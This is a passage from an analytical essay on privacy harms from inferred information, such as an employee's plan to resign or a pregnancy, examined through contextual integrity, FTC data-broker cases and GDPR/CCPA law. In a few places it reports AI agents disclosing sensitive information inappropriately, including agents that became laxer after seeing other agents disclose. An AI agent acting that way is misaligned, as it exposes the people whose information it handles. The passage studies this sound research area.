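An employer that depends on one person can protect itself more directly by agreeing a longer notice period or training a deputy. It could also have the agent estimate only how many people in a department of 500 will leave this year, so that the manager could plan recruitment without learning anything about Dana. But in a team of four, such an estimate might come close to identifying her.

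The manager's use of the information matters too, but use isn't one of the five parameters. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add it, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Without it, an assessor would describe the flow of information in the same way whether the manager used it to give Dana a pay rise or to deny her a promotion.

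A recruiter who reads Dana's profile on a professional network and guesses that she might welcome an offer is doing what people there expect of recruiters. The inference helps match people with work, which is the purpose of the job market. If the guess is wrong, Dana gets an unwanted message and can reply that she isn't interested, whereas she has no such chance to correct a report to her manager.

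The judgement changes if the recruiter's agent links her to an anonymous forum account where she complained about her boss, because she posted there expecting readers not to know who she was. The recruiter would also break a norm of confidentiality by tipping off her employer or selling a list of people about to change jobs. Either disclosure would make the recruiter's otherwise harmless guess much like the predictions that hiQ sold.

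**Her own assistant.** Dana may want her assistant to work out that she is leaving so that it can help her prepare, but it risks using that information in another context. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that takes information a user shared when seeking health advice and later uses it to write an email to a colleague. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about assistants that work with both personal and professional data. If Dana asks hers to decline a project that begins in June, it might explain that she expects to have left by then. That would reveal her plan to people she was keeping it from, even though nobody had spied on her.

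The assistant is rarely the only recipient. The company that runs it may store the conversation, and if Dana uses a work account, her employer may be able to read it. An assessor should judge the flow to each recipient separately. Information that reaches only Dana can still cause harm if she is undecided, because repeated reminders about her departure might push her towards leaving.

### Whether drawing a conclusion can violate a right

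These judgements concern who receives the conclusion. It is harder to judge whether somebody wrongs Dana simply by working out her plan from information she made public. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that this inference doesn't violate her right to privacy. According to his Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anybody's right to privacy.

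In one of Mainz's examples, Jones is proud of his pickup truck and often tells his neighbour Tim about it. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that people who own this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He concludes that Jones probably does too, although Jones wants to keep his politics private. Jones volunteered the information about the truck, and Tim obtained everything else legitimately. Mainz can't see how a series of legitimate steps could end in a violation. He compares his view with Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

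Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson took the opposite view in 2019. As Mainz presents their argument, people waive their right to privacy over a fact only if they intend to make that fact public. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote donations of genetic data for research. She doesn't realise that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep private. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy, because she didn't intend to make her illness public. By the same reasoning, publishing a conference talk doesn't waive Dana's right to privacy over a plan to resign.

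It is easy to side with Annabel, partly because Brian goes to the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson also consider a case without publication, in which Sherlock Holmes meets her at a party and deduces her illness from the stories she tells. They accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy if he knows she is keeping the illness private and tries to work it out anyway, even if he tells nobody.

Mainz replies that this would turn ordinary thought into a violation of rights. People constantly draw conclusions about each other, and he says the standard view is that a thought violates nobody's rights until somebody acts on it. He also thinks Rumbold and Wilson's position has absurd consequences. If Tim knew that he couldn't help guessing how truck owners vote, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones talked about the truck. Mainz also doubts that a waiver of rights has to be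 intentional, because under some accounts of consent, what people communicate can count as a waiver even if they didn't intend one.

The appeal to ordinary thought is convincing for Holmes, but less so for the manager's agent. Holmes could hardly avoid noticing things at a party, whereas the agent investigates Dana because somebody told it to. It opens pages, links accounts, stores what it finds and sends a report. Dana could object to any of these acts without trying to control what the manager thinks. Mainz extends his principle to inferences made by computer, but in his example Tim only reads the result and forms a belief about his neighbour.

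Mainz's argument also relies on information being "closed under entailment", which he takes to mean that people who waive their privacy over some information also waive it over whatever others infer from it. That is plausible for a deduction, but Dana's public records don't entail that she is leaving. Even on generous assumptions, they made it only 55 per cent likely. Mainz says the type of inference makes no relevant difference. But if people waive their privacy over everything that their public records make more likely, they have very little left. He also stipulates that the inference is correct, which the manager can't do.

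The principle doesn't excuse inferences from information obtained by deception, and Mainz is willing to concede that companies obtained much of their data illegitimately. In one of his cases, Facebook infers the politics of someone without an account from what that person's friends have posted. He thinks the inference alone violates no right to privacy, but accepts that Facebook might act wrongly by using it to manipulate voters. Facebook may also have gathered the person's details improperly by importing contacts from friends' phones.

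Mainz's conclusions go further than his argument supports. He suggests that data analytics is morally permissible in surprisingly many cases, and that lawmakers who want the law to follow morality should probably not extend privacy law to inferences from legitimately obtained information. But as his Facebook example shows, an act can be wrong without violating a right to privacy. If the manager blocks Dana's promotion because of a correct inference, the Inference Principle doesn't settle whether that is fair. Lawmakers may also have good reason to regulate an inference because of what people are likely to do with it.

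Nissenbaum would reject Mainz's claim that legitimate steps guarantee a legitimate result, since she uses her fertiliser example to argue against that reasoning. Mainz could answer that building a bomb is a wrongful step, whereas drawing a conclusion isn't. This is a good answer as long as whoever draws the conclusion keeps it to themselves. An agent that reports it to an employer takes a further step that needs justifying, and an assessor can judge that step without deciding whether thoughts can violate rights.

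### Regulating by harm and risk

In his 2023 article *Data Is What Data Does*, the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove proposed that the law regulate according to harm and risk rather than categories of sensitive data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite him when they criticise the growing willingness to give up on those categories.

In Dana's case, a regulator following Solove's proposal would ask what could happen to her if her employer used a conference talk to predict her resignation. It wouldn't need to decide whether the talk is sensitive. This approach helps with data that has no evident meaning, because a regulator can check whether one group of employees gets smaller pay rises even if nobody knows what its members have in common.

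People often can't prove harm, or can prove it only when it is too late. Dana may never learn why she missed a promotion, and a woman planning to leave a violent partner needs protection before he finds out. A regulator can act on risk instead, but must estimate how likely and how serious the harm is. Under contextual integrity, an assessor can object as soon as the information is about to reach the wrong recipient.

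Engelmann and Nissenbaum would keep regulating data types and also regulate the other four parameters. They point to American health privacy rules, which already specify who may receive different types of health information, in what role and under what conditions. Their complaint about conceptual overfitting is a weaker answer to Solove, because a bad inference can harm Dana as much as a good one if a manager believes it.

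The two approaches are compatible, since Nissenbaum's evaluation includes harms and benefits to the people affected. An assessor can use the five parameters to find flows that break a norm, then use the likely harm to decide which to deal with first.

### Objections and replies

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), law professor Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted the theory as law, even neutral judges would end up favouring companies over the individuals who sue them.

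One reason is that the two sides can describe the same context differently. Nissenbaum has compared using Google to doing research in a public library, which would keep readers' records confidential. Google might say that its users are customers, or even products for its advertisers. It could also use the library comparison itself. Diamantis had to hand over a driving licence to get a library card, so Google could argue that it may demand identification before anyone searches. In a dispute with Dana, her employer's lawyers could say that the relevant context was professional networking, where she displayed her profile to everyone, including her manager.

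Diamantis suggests that judges could give priority to one party's view of the context, such as the subject's. An assessor can adopt this rule before looking at any case. In Dana's case, the assessor would then ask what she would have expected when she wrote her profile. Diamantis doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity, because one person's view would replace the social context. That objection matters less to an assessor, who mainly needs a rule that produces consistent decisions and protects the person with less power.

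Judges would also have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values without any ranking, and Diamantis expects this vagueness to help whichever side can afford better lawyers. The health privacy rules show that legislators can weigh such values beforehand and give judges a more specific question, such as whether a hospital sent a record to someone who was allowed to have it. A firm could similarly forbid managers to use AI to predict whether a particular employee will resign. But companies can lobby legislators as well as hire lawyers, so specific rules don't remove their advantage.

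Diamantis also warns that companies can change norms gradually. If each new practice differs only slightly from the last, nobody may notice a violation, and the latest practice becomes the standard for judging the next. An employer might begin with forecasts for the whole firm, then give managers forecasts for their teams and eventually for individuals. Mistaken court rulings would add to the problem, because a company that wrongly loses can change the practice slightly and try again, but if it wrongly wins, people get used to the practice and the norm shifts.

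Nissenbaum has acknowledged this danger and hopes that social contexts are robust enough to prevent it. Her evaluation of purposes is a better defence, because an assessor can still find that a practice undermines employment after everyone has become used to it. But this works only if the assessor examines established practices as well as new ones. Diamantis would also ban some practices outright, whatever people come to accept, and mentions facial recognition in public spaces as a candidate. Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory would protect privacy better.

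AI agents create another problem because they work across contexts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed such agents. A single instruction can lead an agent to act in several services, so the relevant contexts and norms may be difficult to identify in advance. If Dana asks her assistant to get her affairs in order by spring, it may deal with her bank, her pension provider and her work calendar. Agents may also change the norms that other agents follow. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose information.

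Jenkins and colleagues report that some people would discard contextual integrity because the places where agents operate don't yet have well-defined norms, while others think its basic idea is sound and only its application needs to change. Nissenbaum's later version of the procedure supports keeping it, since an assessor can evaluate a new flow of information without finding an old norm. The procedure is less useful to an agent that must decide, while writing an email, whether to mention that Dana will be gone by June. The agent needs a default for such cases, such as using information only for the task Dana supplied it for unless she agrees to another use.

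Machine-learning researchers have adopted the theory, but often only part of it. Diamantis cites a 2017 review, co-written by Nissenbaum, which found that none of the computer science papers it covered had based their technical work on the part of the theory that evaluates whether norms are justified. *Got a Secret?* also criticises benchmarks for language models that reduce context to the wording of a task, such as whether the user is emailing a boss or chatting with a friend.

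Recent tests are more realistic. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents work in several applications and must share some information while withholding whatever is inappropriate for the context. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tests 12 agents. In its opening example, someone in human resources asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate based on information in Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent violates contextual integrity. But a benchmark measures only whether agents follow the norms its designers chose. If the designers assume that managers may know who is about to resign, an agent can get full marks for reporting Dana.

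Such tests may also overlook inferences. *AgentCIScope* focuses on agents that retrieve sensitive information and disclose it unnecessarily. The manager's agent could quote no private records and still report that Dana will probably leave by June. An assessor should therefore include cases in which the individual records are harmless to share but the conclusion drawn from them would be harmful.

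## What enforcement against data brokers treats as harmful

American regulators have had to decide when individually harmless records become harmful, mostly in cases against data brokers. A data broker is a company that collects people's personal data, usually without dealing with them directly, and sells it or conclusions drawn from it. The main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and many of its cases concern phone location data. All the FTC's broker cases described here ended in settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them. They are therefore better evidence of what the FTC objects to than of what a court would forbid.

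### The unfairness test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people, but it can be unfair even if the company tells no lies. In 1994 Congress limited unfairness to practices that meet three conditions:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
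3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

In *Memorandum Decision and Order*, a ruling in the FTC's case against the data broker Kochava, Judge Winmill (2023) explained how courts apply these conditions. A small harm to many people can amount to a substantial injury. A company can also be responsible for harm that someone else inflicts if its own conduct created a significant risk of that harm. For the second condition, courts ask whether people had a free and informed choice.

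When courts weigh the benefits of a practice, they consider which benefits would be lost under the FTC's proposed remedy. This helped the FTC against Kochava, because the agency at first wanted the company only to remove data about sensitive places, which would preserve most of the benefits of location data. Judge Winmill also held that the FTC didn't have to name another law that Kochava had broken, although a federal appeals court elsewhere had required this. The FTC can therefore apply the test to new practices before legislators have written rules for them, at least in courts that agree with Winmill.

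### What Kochava sold

When the FTC sued Kochava in August 2022, it alleged that the company's location data could be used to trace people to reproductive health clinics, places of worship and domestic violence shelters (FTC, 2022). The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) describes Kochava's business in more detail.

Kochava bought location records from other brokers. Each record contained a time, a pair of coordinates and an advertising identifier, a code that a phone's operating system assigns so that advertisers can recognise the device. Kochava advertised 94 billion records a month, often accurate to within 10 metres. Until about June 2022, it offered a free sample on Amazon's data marketplace. An applicant could use a personal email address, give "self" as the company and "business" as the purpose, and get approval within a day. One day of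 the sample covered more than 61 million devices. In the sample, the FTC found a phone that had visited a women's reproductive health clinic and traced the phone to a single-family house.

According to the FTC, Kochava also linked and aggregated data for its customers. One product connected the advertising identifiers of more than 300 million people in the United States to names, home addresses and up to 300 other facts about each person. Another recorded what people did in over 275,000 phone apps. Kochava also sold "audience segments", lists of devices whose owners share a characteristic.

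One Kochava segment, "Expecting Parents", contained 11.4 million devices and was based on people's use of apps that track pregnancy, ovulation or menstruation. This was much cruder than Target's pregnancy score, because people track their periods for many reasons, including to avoid getting pregnant. The segment must have been wrong about a lot of people. The FTC didn't estimate how many, and its case didn't depend on the label being accurate.

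Kochava denied that customers could combine its products in this way, saying that the data feeds were separate and unlinked. The two sides settled before the dispute went to trial.

### Two rulings on inferred facts

Judge Winmill dismissed the FTC's original complaint against Kochava in May 2023 but let the agency try again. One of the FTC's two arguments for injury was that buyers could use Kochava's data to find people who had visited sensitive places and then stigmatise, discriminate against or attack them. Winmill accepted that this could be a substantial injury, but the law requires the harm to be likely, and the FTC had alleged only that it was possible.

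The second alleged injury was the loss of privacy itself. Winmill agreed that a severe invasion of privacy could be enough, but thought this one less severe for three reasons. Buyers could learn private facts from the coordinates only by inference, and inferences are often unreliable. Someone who visits a cancer clinic twice in a week may have cancer, or may be visiting a friend or servicing equipment. Buyers could also get much of the same information lawfully, by watching people in the street or checking property records. And the FTC hadn't indicated how many people were affected.

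The first reason is a sensible measure of how much Kochava revealed but a poor measure of harm, because people also act on wrong inferences. The second reason is more worrying for Dana, because her manager's agent uses only pages that anyone can read.

The FTC filed a new complaint in June 2023 with examples of harm that had already happened. In one, a group used phone location data to identify a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with gay people, and he had to resign. In others, advertisers guessed what women were about to do and tried to change their minds before they did it. A broker in Massachusetts had sent advertisements about abortion and its alternatives to people whose phones had been in or near clinic waiting rooms, a segment called "abortion-minded women". Another group's advertisements reportedly told women who had taken a first abortion pill that it might not be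 too late to save the pregnancy. Some of the people these advertisers reached may only have been accompanying a friend.

Although none of these examples involved Kochava's data, Winmill ruled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) that harm from similar data supported the claim that Kochava's sales were likely to cause harm too, and he let the case proceed. He also gave less weight to his earlier point about inference, because Kochava was now accused of drawing conclusions itself as well as selling raw coordinates, and its other data made those conclusions more reliable. Daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment, he wrote, "leaves little to the imagination." He distinguished Kochava's combined profiles from "bits and pieces" of data that buyers could get elsewhere.

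Winmill had to assume at this stage that the FTC's allegations were true, so he decided only that its claim was plausible. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* overstates the ruling by describing him as finding that such sales constitute substantial injury.

### The Kochava order

In July 2024 the FTC added Collective Data Solutions, a subsidiary that had taken over at least part of Kochava's broker business, to its case against Kochava. Kochava settled a separate class action in November 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026), and agreed among other things to filter out sensitive locations and restrict the use of its data for machine learning. The FTC's commissioners then voted 2–0 to approve a settlement, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026), and the agency filed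 it on 4 May 2026.

Winmill signed the *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho on 25 June. The order lasts ten years, and the court keeps the power to enforce it. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The order bans both companies from selling or sharing precise location data associated with sensitive places. These are medical facilities, religious organisations, schools and childcare providers, shelters and services for homeless people or survivors of domestic violence, and military or federal law-enforcement sites. An exception applies only if the company deals directly with the person, has their express consent, and uses the data to provide a service they directly asked for. Brokers rarely deal directly with the people in their data, so they will seldom qualify.

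To get valid consent, a company must explain what it collects and why, in a notice separate from its privacy policy or terms of service. The notice must link to a description of who receives the data and to an easy way to withdraw consent. Closing a pop-up doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through a manipulative design. The FTC's complaint reproduces a screen from a cash-back app that would clearly fail these requirements. Under the words "Let's get you some cash", the app requests the user's location to show nearby offers, without mentioning Kochava.

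The order also requires Collective Data Solutions to confirm that people consented to the collection, use and disclosure of the location data it gets from suppliers. It must do this within 30 days of signing up a new supplier and every year after that, and it must stop using any location data for which it can't confirm consent. Kochava has to meet the same requirements before it deals in such data again.

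The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), as filed in May, also gives people ways to withdraw consent and have their location data deleted, each within 30 days. The companies had 90 days from the judge's signature to anonymize older data collected without consent or make it non-sensitive, so that deadline passed in late September.

### What the order leaves out

The Yale Journal on Regulation article, by Stephanie Nguyen and two other former regulators, compares Kochava's order unfavourably with the FTC's 2024 order against another location broker, X-Mode. The main differences are these:

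| | X-Mode (2024) | Kochava (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Union offices, prisons and associations serving ethnic groups | Covered | Not covered |
| Military and federal law-enforcement sites | Not covered | Covered |
| The company's own use of sensitive location data | Banned, with exceptions | No general ban |
| How long the company may keep data | Only as long as the purpose requires | Until a deletion date the company sets |
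| Length of the order | 20 years | 10 years |

The article wrongly lists schools and childcare among the places that the new order omits. Its other two criticisms are fair but need qualifying. Kochava's order forbids using suppliers' location data without confirmed consent, so the lack of a general ban matters mainly when people have consented. A company could then still use the data to sort people by their clinic visits and decide which advertisements or prices to show them. The order also forbids keeping new types of data indefinitely, but does not explicitly forbid this for the types the companies already collect.

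Nguyen and her co-authors also point out that a list of sensitive places can't protect someone whose ordinary movements are revealing. A stalker who knows which coffee shop a woman visits each morning can find her without knowing that she once stayed at a shelter. In its first complaint, the FTC had already shown that location data can reveal a routine. The phone it traced from the clinic was also at one address on at least three evenings in a week.

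An even larger gap is that the order's main bans cover only location data, although much of the FTC's complaint was about profiles, app use and audience segments. Kochava compiled its "Expecting Parents" list from people's use of apps, so the ban on sensitive locations wouldn't stop the company from selling it. The companies must run a privacy programme that covers all personal data, but that is a much looser requirement than a ban.

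### Selling locations and selling conclusions

The FTC charged Kochava with one count of unfairness that covered both the data and the conclusions drawn from it. In its case against Gravy Analytics and Venntel, the FTC brought a separate charge over the conclusions. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the companies claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Gravy sold to businesses, and its subsidiary Venntel sold to government customers. FTC commissioner Bedoya summarised the three charges as selling data that tied people to sensitive places, collecting and using location data without verifying consent, and selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion. Biometric Update's *FTC cracks down on two data brokers* reports that the third charge was against Gravy alone.

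The consent charge is about how the companies obtained and used the records. Gravy asked its suppliers for samples of the notices they showed consumers, but kept using data from suppliers that refused. One supplier said that its app users had agreed to the use of their data for marketing, advertising and analytics, yet Gravy passed the data to Venntel for sale to government customers.

The third charge would matter even if every supplier had obtained consent. Gravy offered more than 1,100 segments, including "New Parents/Expecting", which it based on attendance at birthing classes and breastfeeding groups. For one customer, it identified the phones of people at specific churches and sorted them by how often their owners attended. Another segment, "In-Market Insurance Buyers", included people who seemed to be getting married or having children. Gravy used these inferred attributes to infer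 a plan to buy insurance, much as Target did with pregnancy.

The Kochava complaint mentions an unnamed customer that bought Kochava's location data and sold a segment also called "New Parents/Expecting". The customer's description of the segment matches Gravy's word for word, so the customer was probably Gravy. Kochava had itself bought the data from other brokers. After a woman agreed to share her location with an app, her phone's records probably changed hands several times before anyone labelled her as pregnant.

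The FTC finalized its order against Gravy and Venntel in January 2025 (FTC, 2025). It had brought a similar case against Mobilewalla, which bought data from other brokers instead of collecting it from consumers (*Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, Federal Register, 2024). Mobilewalla also took data from real-time bidding exchanges, where companies compete to show someone an advertisement and receive information about that person before anyone wins. Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, then the FTC's majority, objected that Mobilewalla kept this information even when it didn't place an advertisement. Mobilewalla also sold audience segments such as Hispanic churchgoers and pregnant women.

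The commissioners disagreed about whether drawing and selling such conclusions was unfair in itself. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the parts of both cases that concerned consent. He wrote that a company breaks the law if it categorises data collected without consent and then sells the categories (quoted in Proskauer). But he dissented from the charges that treated sorting people by sensitive characteristics as a separate violation. He also doubted that anyone could draw a principled line between intimate and other information, and cited the Supreme Court's refusal to draw one in a case about thermal imaging (footnote reproduced in Federal Register, 2024).

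Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and the Kochava order is consistent with his position, since it regulates consent in detail but does little about the conclusions drawn about people. InMarket, another location company, had a segment called "wealthy and not healthy". The FTC's January 2024 order against InMarket had gone further than the Kochava order by banning products that categorise or target people based on sensitive locations.

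### Registration, deletion and fines

Under California's Delete Act, data brokers must register with the state, and a Californian can tell all registered brokers to delete their data with one verified request. Proskauer calls the system for these requests, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, the first of its kind. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform for new requests at least every 45 days. Connecticut has passed a law requiring a similar system by July 2028.

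In January 2026 California's privacy agency fined Datamasters, a Texas reseller, $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker. The company had sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions. Most people would find these lists disturbing, but the violation was the failure to register. Such cases are easy to prove because the agency doesn't have to show that a list was accurate or that it hurt anyone. The fine therefore gives little guidance on which lists a registered broker may sell.

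Disputes over fines can be similarly uninformative about harm. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined the largest American mobile carriers almost $200 million for sharing customers' locations without proper consent. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 on the carriers' challenge, which was about whether the agency could impose such fines without a jury trial. An assessor can't use that dispute to decide which uses of location data are harmful.

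### False claims about intent, and prices based on real ones

Some companies have claimed to detect intentions when they couldn't. Cox Media Group, an American media company, told advertisers that its Active Listening service could use conversations near people's devices to learn what they planned to buy. The false claims led to orders in August 2026 worth $930,000. An assessor should therefore test a vendor's claims about its agent. If a company sells an agent that "knows who is about to quit" and it performs no better than the base rate, the buyer may have been deceived.

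Personalised pricing raises the opposite problem, because it is most profitable when the inference is right. A seller uses data about each customer to estimate the most that person would pay. Customers have a reason to keep that amount private, since revealing it loses them the chance of a lower price.

The FTC began studying personalised pricing in July 2024. According to the National Law Review, Commissioner Ferguson supported the study as a way to find out whether companies use private data to affect what people pay. In January 2025 he and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected to the release of preliminary summaries, which he considered rushed. Their objection was about the evidence and its timing, and the study didn't establish that personalised pricing was unfair.

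The unfairness test shows what such evidence would need to cover. A higher price is a more tangible injury than a loss of privacy, and it is hard to avoid if shoppers can't see what others pay. But a seller may charge some people less than it would if everyone paid the same price, so the third condition depends on who gains and who loses. The injury was easy to describe in a related case against General Motors because drivers could see it on a bill. The FTC alleged that the company had sold data about people's driving without their consent, and that some drivers then faced higher insurance premiums or lost their cover.

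### What carries over to an agent

The unfairness test applies to business practices, so the most likely target would be the company that sells the agent. The test probably wouldn't reach a violent partner who uses an agent at home. It's also uncertain whether it would protect Dana, because it protects consumers and her employer could argue that she is an employee. None of these cases settles that question.

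Suppose a company sells reports on named employees to any manager who asks. Winmill's second ruling would help the FTC, because the company would be drawing conclusions itself and could be responsible for what managers did with them. If it didn't check who was asking or why, harm would be more likely, as it was with Kochava's lax approval of its free sample. But the FTC would still need evidence that harm was likely, such as cases of employers using similar predictions to deny promotions. Because the number of people affected would also matter, the FTC would have a much weaker case over one report on Dana than over a service that screens every employee at hundreds of firms.

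The company's best defence would be that its agent reads only public pages. Winmill's first ruling supports this because he thought people had a weaker privacy interest in information that others could get lawfully. In his second ruling, he treated a combined profile differently from its parts, but Kochava's profiles included app use and other facts that nobody could observe in public. Neither ruling clearly covers an agent that combines only public records.

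The FTC would also find it harder to show that Dana couldn't avoid the injury. Kochava got people's locations through apps that never mentioned it, whereas Dana chose to publish her profile. The FTC could reply that she couldn't have known what an agent would conclude from her profile, and that staying off professional networks would damage her career. This reply seems good but would be weaker if the site had warned her that employers use profiles to predict resignations.

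The third condition may be easier for the FTC to meet. Against Kochava, it could argue that removing a few kinds of places would keep most of the benefits of location data. In Dana's case, the company would have to explain what benefit justified naming her when a forecast for her whole department was available.

The remedies transfer less well to agents. Supplier checks would work if the agent bought data from a broker, because the agent's operator could demand evidence of consent, but a public web page comes with no such evidence. Deletion is also less effective against an agent that keeps no database, since it can repeat the search. A Californian's deletion request would reduce what the agent could buy from registered brokers, but it wouldn't remove a conference programme from the web.

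Whether the FTC could object to the conclusion itself depends on the disagreement over Gravy. If the law covers only how a company obtained the data, as Ferguson argued, using an agent that lawfully reads public pages is unlikely to count as unfair. The FTC could challenge the sale of the conclusion along the lines of its third charge against Gravy, but that charge concerned health, politics and religion, so the FTC would have to argue that a plan to resign deserves similar protection. If Dana's manager runs the agent in-house, nothing is sold, and the FTC would also have to show that using the conclusion was unfair.

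## Checking which laws cover inferred information

The FTC has to show that a company's conduct is likely to hurt people before it can act against the company for unfairness. The main privacy laws of the European Union and California apply sooner, when a company starts handling personal information. An assessor therefore needs to check whether a conclusion about someone is personal information, whether it is sensitive, whether it matters that the sources were public, and who may see, correct or delete it.

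In an invented case, Mara posts under her own name on a public social media account. In one month she asks which soft cheeses contain unpasteurised milk, gives up her place in a half-marathon and shares a photo of a newly painted spare room. A baby-goods retailer's agent reads these posts and records in the marketing database that Mara is probably pregnant and likely to buy a pram by May. She has told only her partner. She could live in either France or California. The retailer does business in both places and is large enough for California's law to cover it.

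### Is an inferred intention personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Predictions and opinions can qualify. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the definition covers assessments of a person as well as facts. The GDPR also defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, interests, behaviour or performance at work. Mara's retailer is clearly profiling her, and so is the manager whose agent investigates Dana. Profiling isn't illegal in itself, but it requires one of the GDPR's legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.

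Deciding when someone who posts under a pseudonym is identifiable is harder. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a negotiating document, restates the current test, which covers every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, directly or indirectly, given the cost, time and available technology. An account that nobody would have tried to trace ten years ago may therefore be personal data now that an agent can try for a few dollars, as Lermen and colleagues' agent did.

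The European Commission tried to narrow the definition of personal data in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under one amendment, data would not necessarily be personal for the company holding it just because somebody else could identify the person. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission said it was taking account of a September 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice affirmed that pseudonymised data can be personal in certain circumstances. If Mara had used a pseudonym, a company without the means to trace her could have relied on the amendment to collect her posts without the GDPR applying.

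Member states removed the amendment from their draft in February 2026 and kept it out of the negotiating position they agreed in October, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Data Protection Supervisor had warned that the amendment "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing definition of personal data applies.

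The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly lists inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone, covering things such as their preferences, characteristics, predispositions or behaviour. A prediction that Mara will buy a pram easily fits this definition. In a March 2022 opinion, California's attorney general explained that an inference counts only if the business uses it to build a profile. If a shop works out a customer's full postcode only to deliver a parcel, that inference doesn't count. Courts don't have to follow the attorney general's opinions, but they usually give them weight.

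### Does it become sensitive?

The GDPR bans the use of some kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These "special categories" include political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation (Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* quotes the full list). Intentions are not on the list, so Dana's plan to resign is ordinary personal data. But a plan to join a union or have fertility treatment would reveal something that is on the list.

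Information can also reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, usually called C-184/20, from August 2022. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. One person who hadn't filed a declaration challenged the resulting sanction. The Court found the publication rule disproportionate, partly because anyone on the internet could combine the published transactions into a detailed picture of someone's private life. It also ruled that publishing information liable to reveal sexual orientation indirectly, such as a partner's name, counts as processing sensitive data. Addleshaw Goddard's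 *CJEU issue decision on special category data* notes that the same reasoning covers the other special categories.

A partner's name makes someone's sexual orientation fairly obvious, whereas a question about cheese is weak evidence of pregnancy. Later rulings suggest that the ban still covers the retailer's inference, even if the retailer labels the pregnancy as only probable. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that it doesn't matter whether the sensitive information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though customers might have been buying for somebody else. The prediction about the pram is sensitive too, because it reveals the pregnancy.

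These rulings are much harder to apply to Mara's posts. If her question about cheese became health data once somebody could infer a pregnancy from it, the social network hosting it would also need an exception, as would almost anyone who keeps ordinary records about people. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) proposes that the special rules should depend on actual use, intent and risk of harm instead of the presence of sensitive attributes. This would still cover the retailer, which set out to find pregnant women. It might not cover a company whose agent exposed a pregnancy by accident, though the result could be just as bad for Mara.

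The Commission considered a cruder solution. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a leaked draft of the omnibus limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. The statement "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but a visit to a health clinic would not, nor would a pregnancy that a company inferred and the woman hadn't announced. The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, the umbrella group of national regulators, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

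The omnibus could still weaken protection in other ways. One proposed exception would let sensitive data stay in an AI system if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects to this exception because it fears that sensitive data, whether stated or inferred, would be less protected, especially in large and opaque systems. The exception seems a poor defence for the retailer, which could easily delete one line about Mara from a database.

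California also treats information about health, religious beliefs and sexual orientation as sensitive, but a business doesn't need consent before using it. The person can tell the business to limit use of the information to what is necessary for the goods or services they asked for. This right applies only when the business aims to infer characteristics about the person, so it covers what the retailer's agent does. But Mara has no reason to object unless she knows or suspects what the agent has concluded.

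### Does it matter that the sources were public?

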